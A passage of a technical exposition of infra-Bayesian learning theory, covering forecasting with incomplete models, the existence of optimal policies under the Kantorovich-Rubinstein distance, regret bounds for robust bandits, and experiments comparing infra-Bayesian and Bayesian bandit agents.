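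The forecaster may never learn anything about the first bits. If they come from a fair coin and no other model in the family concerns them, the forecaster may give 1 a probability of 0.9 forever, or swing between extremes, and its forecasts will still be consistent with the model. An adversary could read each forecast and set the first bit to the value with the lower forecast probability. The forecaster would still learn the copying rule, but anyone who used its forecasts to guess first bits would always be wrong. If the first bits come from a fair coin, adding the model "each first bit is 1 with probability between 0.45 and 0.55" to the family would eventually bring the forecasts for those bits into that range.

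For predictions of only the next observation, this example belongs to an older setting called sleeping experts, in which each expert predicts only at certain times. Incomplete models can also restrict one property of an observation, such as whether it is odd, and they apply to longer sequences of future observations.

### Keeping every gambler from getting rich

Kosoy's proof treats forecasts as betting odds. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, shows how closely bets and merging are related. Two forecasters give probabilities for each observation, and each faces a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at that forecaster's odds without risking more than he has. Vovk gives the gamblers strategies for which, after N steps, the product of their fortunes is exactly

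1/(ρ₁ρ₂⋯ρ_N)², where ρ_n = Σ √(P_n(x)·Q_n(x)), summed over the possible observations x.

Here P_n and Q_n are the two forecasts at step n, and ρ_n is 1 only if they are equal. If one forecaster always gives heads probability 0.5 and the other 0.6, the product after 1,000 tosses is about 25,700, so one of the gamblers has at least 160 units. This holds for every sequence of tosses, however they are generated. Two forecasters who both keep such gamblers from making unbounded gains must therefore come to agree.

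Kosoy reverses the argument and chooses the forecasts so that no gambler from a countable list can get rich. The method adapts the logical inductors of Scott Garrabrant and co-authors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A bet is a continuous function β(F, x) of the forecast F and the sequence x. It pays β(F, x) minus the expectation of β(F, ·) under F, so its expected payoff under the forecast is zero.

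For any such bet, some forecast prevents the gambler from winning. With a single coin toss, let s(p) be the gambler's stake on heads when the forecast is p. If s(p) = 0 for some p, we announce that p and no money changes hands. Otherwise, since s is continuous, it has the same sign for every p. If it is always positive, we announce p = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on heads and loses on tails. If it is always negative, we announce p = 0. For whole sequences, a fixed-point theorem gives a forecast that puts all its probability on the sequences where β(F, x) is largest, so no sequence can pay more than the average. The theorem requires a compact space of beliefs and continuous bets.

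To handle countably many gamblers, Kosoy limits how much each can lose and combines their bets with weights that shrink quickly enough to keep the total possible loss finite. At every step, the forecaster ensures that the combined bet cannot win. One gambler's winnings must then come from the others' losses, so no gambler with limited losses can make an unlimited profit.

Each model M has one gambler for every tolerance ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. The gambler bets only when the forecast is farther than ε from Mₙ. By the duality for credal sets, if the forecast is at distance r from Mₙ, a single test function has a higher expectation under every belief in Mₙ than under the forecast, by r or by an amount as close to r as we like. The gambler bets on such a function and shrinks the stake to zero as r approaches ε, which keeps the bet continuous. If M is true, the expected profit is at least ε/2 times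 the size of the bet, whichever belief in M is correct.

These bets concern the infinite future, so they take time to settle. The gambler makes a new bet only when the possible final values of all earlier bets lie within a range of 1. A martingale argument then shows that, with probability one, the gambler's losses are bounded, and the profit is infinite if the total size of the bets is infinite. The forecaster has ruled out an infinite profit, so the total size is finite. From some point on, the gambler bets at every opportunity, but the advantage shrinks to zero, so the distance between the forecast and the model eventually stays below any number greater than ε. Since this holds for every ε on the list, the distance tends to zero.

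A simpler bet illustrates this for the copying rule. If the forecast gives probability q to a mismatch in the next bit, a bet that pays 1 on a match costs 1 − q. When the rule is true, this bet earns a certain profit of q. A gambler who buys it whenever q exceeds 0.01 gains more than 0.01 each time, so the total profit can be bounded only if q exceeds 0.01 finitely many times.

### What the theorem gives up

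A forecaster with enough incomplete models can learn the full probability distribution of some processes. Consider all models of the form "at every step, the probability of heads is between a and b", with a and b rational. There are countably many, and each is convex. If the tosses come from a coin with bias 0.65, every interval containing 0.65 gives a true model. The forecast converges to all of these models, so its predictions for any fixed number of future tosses converge to the true probabilities. The same approach works for Markov processes if we allow different intervals after different pasts.

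No forecaster, Bayesian or not, can converge to the truth in total variation for every bias in this class. Each forecast gives positive probability to "the long-run frequency of heads is p" for at most countably many values of p. A forecaster has only countably many possible forecasts, because there are only countably many finite sequences of tosses. So for all but countably many biases, every possible forecast gives probability 0 to an event whose true probability is 1, and is therefore at total variation distance 1 from the truth.

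Forecasts can still converge to a model in total variation. For example, a forecaster who always obeys the copying rule is at distance zero from that model. But Kosoy's argument doesn't prove this in general, because it relies on continuous bets. Finitely many observations settle a continuous bet to any required accuracy, but a bet on an event such as "the rule never fails" may never settle.

A forecaster's predictions can converge to a model even while the forecaster remains certain that the model is false. Suppose a Bayesian believes that each pair has the same unknown chance of a mismatch and considers all values of this chance equally likely. After n matching pairs, the probability of a mismatch in the next pair is 1/(n + 2), so the forecasts converge to the copying rule in the rescaled KR metric. Yet after 1,000 matching pairs, the probability that the next 1,000 will all match is only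 about 1/2. The probability that the rule holds forever is always zero, because the prior assigns zero probability to a mismatch chance of exactly zero. If the rule is in fact true, someone using these probabilities to decide whether to rely on it permanently would get the wrong answer at every stage.

The family of models must also be countable. If every point mass were a model, the adversarial sequence that defeats any Bayesian forecaster would defeat this one too.

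Kosoy's theorem gives no rate of convergence. The proof shows that certain sums are finite, but the bound on them can depend on the sequence of observations, so there is no counterpart to the 345 steps for a Bayesian with a grain of truth. The theorem also gives no algorithm. Kosoy leaves computational complexity aside and obtains each forecast from a fixed-point theorem, using a selection theorem to ensure that the forecasts depend measurably on the past. Both of these theorems show that suitable forecasts exist, but not how to compute them. Vovk's strategies are explicit formulas with exact bounds after any number of steps, but they compare two forecasters' predictions of the next observation and do not address incomplete models.

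## Existence of optimal policies, and the distances used in regret bounds

An agent acts as well as forecasts, so each of its hypotheses must specify what could happen under every policy. A causal law does this by assigning each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of beliefs about histories. We can build a causal law from any set of environments. Each environment e yields a belief e^π under π, and Λ(π) is the smallest credal set containing all these beliefs.

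An infra-Bayesian agent looks for the policy π with the highest worst-case expected payoff over Λ(π). For continuous payoffs, the KR distance gives a short proof that such a policy exists. This needs proof because there are infinitely many policies, so their values could approach a level that no policy reaches.

### Policies that agree for a long time

Assume for now that there are finitely many actions and observations, and that policies are deterministic. Suppose π and σ choose the same action after every past of fewer than T steps. In any environment e, every opening of length T then has the same probability under both policies. So TV(m) = 0 for m ≤ T, and the tree formula gives

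W₁(e^π, e^σ) ≤ γ^T.

This bound is the same for every environment, so each e^π is within γ^T of the corresponding e^σ. This remains true when we take mixtures and limits, so the Hausdorff distance between Λ(π) and Λ(σ) is at most γ^T.

The duality theorem for credal sets implies that the worst-case expectations of an L-Lipschitz payoff under the two policies differ by at most L·γ^T. If the payoff is only continuous, we replace it with a Lipschitz function within ε of it everywhere, which changes each worst-case expectation by at most ε. Either way, the worst-case expected payoff is a continuous function of the policy, where policies converge if they agree with the limit policy for longer and longer.

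The space of policies, like the space of histories, is compact because there are finitely many pasts of each length and finitely many actions. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so an optimal policy exists.

The same proof covers an agent with a prior over countably many causal laws. The agent's value is then a weighted sum of worst cases. For a bounded payoff, the tail of this sum is uniformly small, so the sum is also continuous in the policy.

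The bound also shows how far ahead the agent needs to plan. If a policy copies an optimal one for T steps and then acts arbitrarily, its worst-case value for a 1-Lipschitz payoff is within γ^T of the optimum. For γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.01, T = 44 is enough. But with two possible observations per step, a 44-step plan must specify an action for each of about 18 trillion pasts, so comparing all such plans is infeasible.

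### Randomised policies

Unlike an ordinary Bayesian, an agent with a credal set can gain by randomising. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that a random choice can have a strictly better worst case than every deterministic one. Suppose exactly one of two levers yields seeds, and the bird knows nothing about which. Choosing either lever outright guarantees nothing, but choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees a 1/2 probability of getting seeds.

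Optimal policies still exist if we allow randomisation. Let δ_t be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of π and σ after any past of length t. We can couple the histories so that they first separate at step t with probability at most δ_t, which gives

W₁(e^π, e^σ) ≤ Σ γ^t δ_t, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

This bound is also the same for every environment, and the space of randomised policies is compact, so the rest of the proof carries over.

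Infra-Bayesian theory often keeps policies deterministic and treats the choice of a probability distribution over actions as the action. The observation then includes which action the random number generator picked. This allows hypotheses in which the generator is biased or the environment interferes with it.

### What fails with total variation

Suppose the policy π never pulls lever 2, and the policy πₙ pulls it only at step n. The policies πₙ converge to π, but for every n the beliefs πₙ yields are at total variation distance 1 from those π yields. The same was true of the earlier environments that differed only from a late step on. A causal law is therefore generally not continuous in total variation.

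An optimal policy may not exist for payoffs that only total variation can handle. Suppose the agent wins 1 − 1/2^n if it first pulls lever 2 at step n, and nothing if it never does. Waiting one more step always increases the payoff, but waiting forever gives zero, so no policy is optimal. The payoff is bounded but discontinuous at any history in which the agent never pulls the lever, so the KR argument doesn't apply.

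A set of beliefs that is closed in total variation may also lack a belief that attains the worst case. Take the histories that show 0 until step n and 1 from then on, together with all their mixtures, including infinite ones. This set is closed in total variation. If the payoff is γ^n, the worst case over the set is zero, but no belief in the set attains it. The KR closure adds the history that shows 0 forever, which attains the worst case.

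An optimal policy exists under weaker conditions than the proof above uses. In a single environment, the expected payoff is continuous in the policy. The worst case over many environments is the greatest lower bound of these continuous functions. At the limit of a sequence of policies, its value can jump up but not down, which is enough for it to attain its maximum on a compact space.

The uniform bound also implies that a policy close to a good one is good. This can fail if there are infinitely many possible observations. Suppose environment k shows observation k at step 0, and the payoff is 1 if the agent pulls lever 1 at step 1 and 0 otherwise. A policy that always pulls lever 1 has a worst case of 1. Let πₙ differ from it only by pulling lever 2 after seeing observation n. In environment k, πₙ behaves like the original policy for all n > k, but the worst case of every πₙ is 0 because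 it pulls lever 2 in environment n.

### Stationary credal sets

The Hausdorff distance between credal sets is also useful for studying long-run behaviour. Suppose a process moves among the points of X, and when it is at x, we know only that the next point's distribution lies in a credal set K(x). If the belief about the current point can be anything in a credal set A, the possible beliefs about the next point form another set, K(A). To get a member of K(A), we choose a belief in A and, for each x, a belief in K(x). A credal set A is stationary if K(A) = A.

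Suppose X is compact and there is a constant c < 1 such that

d_H(K(x), K(x′)) ≤ c·d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

Then there is exactly one stationary credal set, and applying K repeatedly to any credal set converges to it. (The theorem also holds on complete separable spaces whose distances are at most 1, with a further condition on the sets K(x).)

To prove this, take a 1-Lipschitz function f and let g(x) be its smallest expectation over K(x). By duality for credal sets, g is c-Lipschitz. The smallest expectation of f over K(A) equals the smallest expectation of g over A, and replacing A with B changes this value by at most c·d_H(A, B). By duality again, d_H(K(A), K(B)) ≤ c·d_H(A, B). The credal sets on X form a complete space, so Banach's fixed-point theorem gives the result.

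For example, take two states, 0 and 1, at distance 1. The probability that the next state is 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.4 from state 0, and between 0.7 and 0.9 from state 1. The Hausdorff distance between these intervals is 0.5, so c = 0.5. If the current probability of state 1 lies in [l, u], the next one lies in

[0.2 + 0.5·l, 0.4 + 0.5·u].

This interval equals [l, u] only when l = 0.4 and u = 0.8. Starting from certainty of state 0, the first three successive intervals are [0.2, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6] and [0.35, 0.7]. The distance from [0.4, 0.8] halves at each step and is below 0.01 after seven steps.

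The process need not converge. If the transition probabilities alternate between their lowest and highest values, the probability of state 1 eventually alternates between about 0.53 and 0.67. The theorem guarantees only that this probability ends up in, or arbitrarily close to, the interval from 0.4 to 0.8.

The earlier theorem about families of transition rules required every rule to shrink distances by the factor c. In this example, the rule with probabilities 0.2 and 0.9 shrinks them only by a factor of 0.7, while the sets shrink by 0.5. If nothing is known about the next state, one possible rule is to stay put, which doesn't shrink distances. But K(0) and K(1) are then the same set, so c = 0 and the present theorem applies.

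Total variation would work as well as the KR distance for two states at distance 1, but not on the interval from 0 to 1. There, the rule that moves x to x/2 halves KR distances, while two different point masses stay at total variation distance 1 however many times the rule is applied.

### Why continuity gives no rate of learning

The regret of a policy under a causal law is how far its worst-case value falls below the best worst-case value any policy can achieve under that law. A collection of causal laws is learnable if we can choose a policy for each discount factor γ such that, under every law in the collection, the regret tends to zero as γ tends to 1.

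If a countable collection of laws is learnable and a prior gives each law i a positive probability ζ_i, then policies that are optimal for this prior also learn the collection. Their average regret under the prior is at most that of the policies that learn the collection, which tends to zero. Their regret under law i is at most their average regret divided by ζ_i, so it also tends to zero.

This result doesn't determine how long learning takes. Consider a lock with 2^20 possible codes, about a million, where a wrong guess reveals only that the code was wrong. Every hypothesis about the code gives a causal law that satisfies the γ^T bound, and every prior has an optimal policy. If all codes are equally likely, the agent still needs about half a million guesses on average. Continuity limits how much a change in policy affects the outcome, but the rate of learning depends on how much information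 the agent's observations provide about which hypothesis is true.

The KR distance doesn't measure how many observations it takes to tell two hypotheses apart. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Point masses at 0.5 and 0.6 are at KR distance 0.1, and one observation is enough to tell them apart. A fair coin and a coin with probability 0.6 of heads, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails, are also at distance 0.1, but it takes hundreds of tosses to tell them apart reliably. Three papers from 2024 to 2026 derive rates for credal hypotheses, and each uses a different measure of closeness.

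### Norms on outcomes and hypotheses

A bandit is a repeated choice among options, called arms, each of which produces an outcome and a reward. In Kosoy's imprecise bandits, which later papers call robust bandits, each arm has a credal set instead of a fixed distribution. In each round, the agent chooses an arm, and an adversary then picks any belief in that arm's credal set to generate the outcome. The true hypothesis specifies the credal sets, and the agent has to learn enough about it to do well. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the best arm guarantees in the worst case.

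In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets traffic lights in a small city. The expected number of leisure trips is fixed, but residents switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. A hypothesis specifies the expected total, and the adversary chooses the split.

Kosoy compares beliefs by their average outcomes, using the norm whose unit ball is the smallest symmetric convex set that contains all the outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, this distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. That is twice the total variation distance, and it equals the KR distance if any two different outcomes are 2 apart. In general, the distance between average outcomes is the largest difference in expectation over linear 1-Lipschitz functions, so it is at most the KR distance.

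The hypotheses are also vectors. A hypothesis z allows the average outcome y for arm x if F(x, z, y) = 0, where F is linear in z and in y separately. The norm of z is the largest size of F(x, z, y) over all arms x and all y in the unit ball.

The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. It chooses the most optimistic of them and plays that hypothesis's best arm τ times. The hypotheses that fit the average outcome exactly form a linear subspace, and the algorithm discards any hypothesis farther from this subspace than a constant divided by √τ. This tolerance reflects the error in an average of τ random outcomes. After T rounds, the regret is at most proportional to √T, up to logarithmic factors.

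The bound also grows with 1/S, where S measures how steeply the constraints cut through the set of possible outcomes. If a constraint only touches the edge of this set, an outcome can nearly satisfy it but still be far from every outcome that does satisfy it. In a disc of radius 1, for example, a point can be within 0.01 of a tangent line but 0.14 from where the line touches the disc.

The agent can avoid regret without identifying the true hypothesis. In another example from the thesis, there are three outcomes, and the beliefs about them form a triangle. Each arm's credal set is the part of a line through the centre that lies inside the triangle, and the hypothesis determines the line's angle. The reward is 1 for one of the outcomes and 0 for the others. The best arm has a line along which that outcome always has probability 1/3. If the adversary always picks the uniform belief, which lies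 on every line, the agent learns nothing about the angle. But every arm then gives an expected reward of 1/3, so the agent has no regret.

Kosoy also proves a bound that grows only logarithmically with T when there is a gap between hypotheses. The gap condition applies to any hypothesis that is at least as optimistic as the truth but whose best arm is not truly optimal. It requires the credal sets that the hypothesis and the truth give to this arm to be some minimum distance apart, measured between their closest members. Two overlapping credal sets can be far apart in the Hausdorff distance, but the adversary can choose a belief they share, so that the data never distinguish the two sets.

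### Hellinger distance and the cost of exploring

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the Hellinger distance. For beliefs on a finite set, it is given by

D_H(μ, ν)² = 1 − Σ √(μ(x)·ν(x)).

The same sum appears in Vovk's formula for the gamblers' fortunes. Over n independent observations it is raised to the nth power, so the number of observations needed to tell two beliefs apart is roughly proportional to 1/D_H². For the fair coin and the 0.6 coin, D_H² is about 0.005, which gives about 200 tosses. For two different point masses, D_H² is 1, however close the points are.

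Total variation is at most √2·D_H, so on a space of diameter at most 1, a small Hellinger distance implies a small KR distance. The converse fails for nearby point masses.

Appel and Kosoy compare credal sets using a one-sided distance D_H(A → B), defined like the earlier r(A, B) but with the Hellinger distance in place of the KR distance. It is zero when B contains A, because the beliefs in A then give no evidence against the hypothesis B.

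Their main quantity, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much reward the agent can lose to hypotheses that are hard to distinguish from its current estimate. The agent chooses probabilities for its actions. An opponent then gives the hypotheses weights that sum to at most 1, keeping the weighted sum of their squared Hellinger distances from the estimate at or below ε². The agent's loss is the weighted sum of the gaps between what each hypothesis's best action guarantees and what the agent expects from its own actions under its estimate. The coefficient is the agent's worst-case loss when it chooses its probabilities to minimize that loss.

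For the lock with N = 2^20 codes, suppose the reward is 1 for the right code and 0 otherwise, and the agent's estimate is that no code works. The agent's best choice is to guess uniformly. Each hypothesis then differs from the estimate only on a guess that the agent makes with probability 1/N, so the constraint limits the total weight to N·ε². The coefficient is the smaller of 1 and N·ε², which is below 1 only when ε < 1/1024.

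In Appel and Kosoy's theorem, the regret after T rounds is at most 2T times the worst-case coefficient, plus terms for errors in the agent's estimates. The value of ε is √(β/T), where β bounds the total squared distance from the estimates to the true hypothesis. For a finite number of hypotheses, they construct an estimator with

β ≤ ln(2·(number of hypotheses)/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

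For the lock with δ = 0.01, β is about 19, so the bound cannot fall below T until T is well above 20 million.

The estimator is a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis, and it keeps the bettors from getting rich, as in Kosoy's 2017 theorem on incomplete models. The bound here is explicit, whereas Kosoy's theorem gave no rate of convergence.

A small one-sided distance doesn't ensure that the agent predicts its reward correctly. Suppose a true hypothesis is that an arm's expected reward is at least 0.7. If the actual reward is always 0.8 and the estimate is always 0.9, the estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, so the distance between them is zero. But the agent overestimates its reward by 0.1 in every round. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits when the estimates are too high.

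Continuity isn't enough to guarantee a power-law regret rate, because the rate depends on how fast the coefficient tends to zero. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power ε^p with p > 0, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, the regret grows no faster than T^q for some q < 1. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, as 1/log(1/ε) does, no algorithm achieves this for any q < 1.

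When there are infinitely many hypotheses, the estimator uses a finite list chosen so that every hypothesis is within ε of one on the list. Appel and Kosoy measure closeness with the two-sided Hausdorff distance built from the Hellinger distance. They enlarge each hypothesis on the list to include every belief within ε of its credal sets. If a hypothesis is true, the enlarged version of a nearby one on the list is therefore also true.

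With this approach, the regret bound for Kosoy's linear bandits grows linearly, rather than quadratically, with the dimension of the hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy also treat robust Markov decision processes, in which the distribution of the next state and reward lies in a credal set. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the regret after T episodes is at most about H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy's algorithms are not computationally efficient.

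### An ellipsoid that grows with the data

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case. Arms are points in one Euclidean ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and a hypothesis imposes linear equations on the arm x and the average outcome y. The vectors (1, x, y) that satisfy the true equations lie in an unknown subspace. If (1, x, y) is at Euclidean distance r from this subspace, the reward falls short of the arm's guaranteed value by at most a constant times r.

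The agent can't compute this distance because it doesn't know the subspace. Instead, it keeps an ellipsoid that covers the directions it has seen so far. It measures a new average outcome by a squared norm p, which is at most 1 exactly when the outcome lies inside the ellipsoid.

The simpler version of the algorithm plays each arm for a block of n rounds and enlarges the ellipsoid if the block's average outcome falls outside it. Only about log n blocks can lead to an enlargement, and each adds at most about n to the regret. Every other block adds about √n. With n = T^(2/3), the total regret is about T^(2/3).

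The better version checks the average after every round and ends the block as soon as n·p reaches 1, where n is now the number of rounds in the block so far. A surprising outcome can therefore end a block after a few rounds. This reduces the regret bound from about T^(2/3) to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound falls from 10,000 to 1,000. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T from their notes.

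Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient algorithm. For example, replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by the beliefs over a finite set, makes finding the best arm hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best arm is easy once the agent knows the hypothesis, but learning is still hard. Existence proofs based on compactness don't address these difficulties.

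### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built does not use the KR distance or any other distance between beliefs. It represents an infradistribution by the finitely many corner points that determine its worst-case expectations. After each observation, it updates these points and chooses the policy with the best worst case from a finite list.

As a check, they ran the agent on four two-armed bandits, with all its uncertainty expressed as ordinary probabilities. Its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

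They then let the reward probabilities change arbitrarily in every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls arm 1. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one corner of the allowed range, so some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2, so the test shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, not that every Bayesian does worse.

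In a version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor predicts that the agent will take only the opaque box. Doing so is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent switched its choice at that threshold. It knew all the pay-offs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

In this problem, the probability of a full box depends directly on the agent's policy, so the continuity proof for ordinary environments doesn't apply. An optimal policy still exists because the predictor's response is continuous in the probability p of taking one box. Suppose the predictor instead filled the opaque box only if p were above 1/2. For p above 1/2, the expected reward would be 11 − p, which approaches 10.5 as p falls towards 1/2. At p = 1/2 the box would be empty and the expected reward would be 0.5, so no policy would be optimal.

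The last experiment is the only one in which the agent learns despite Knightian uncertainty. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of paying −1000. The reported regrets are consistent with this chance being 1% per pull, with 100 pulls per run. The infra-Bayesian agent gives the two arrangements of the arms equal probability, but it has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, so it doesn't assign that a probability.

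| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Choosing at random according to the posterior (Thompson sampling) barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

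The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior when most worlds are risky, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its caution leads to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to its regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means it typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.
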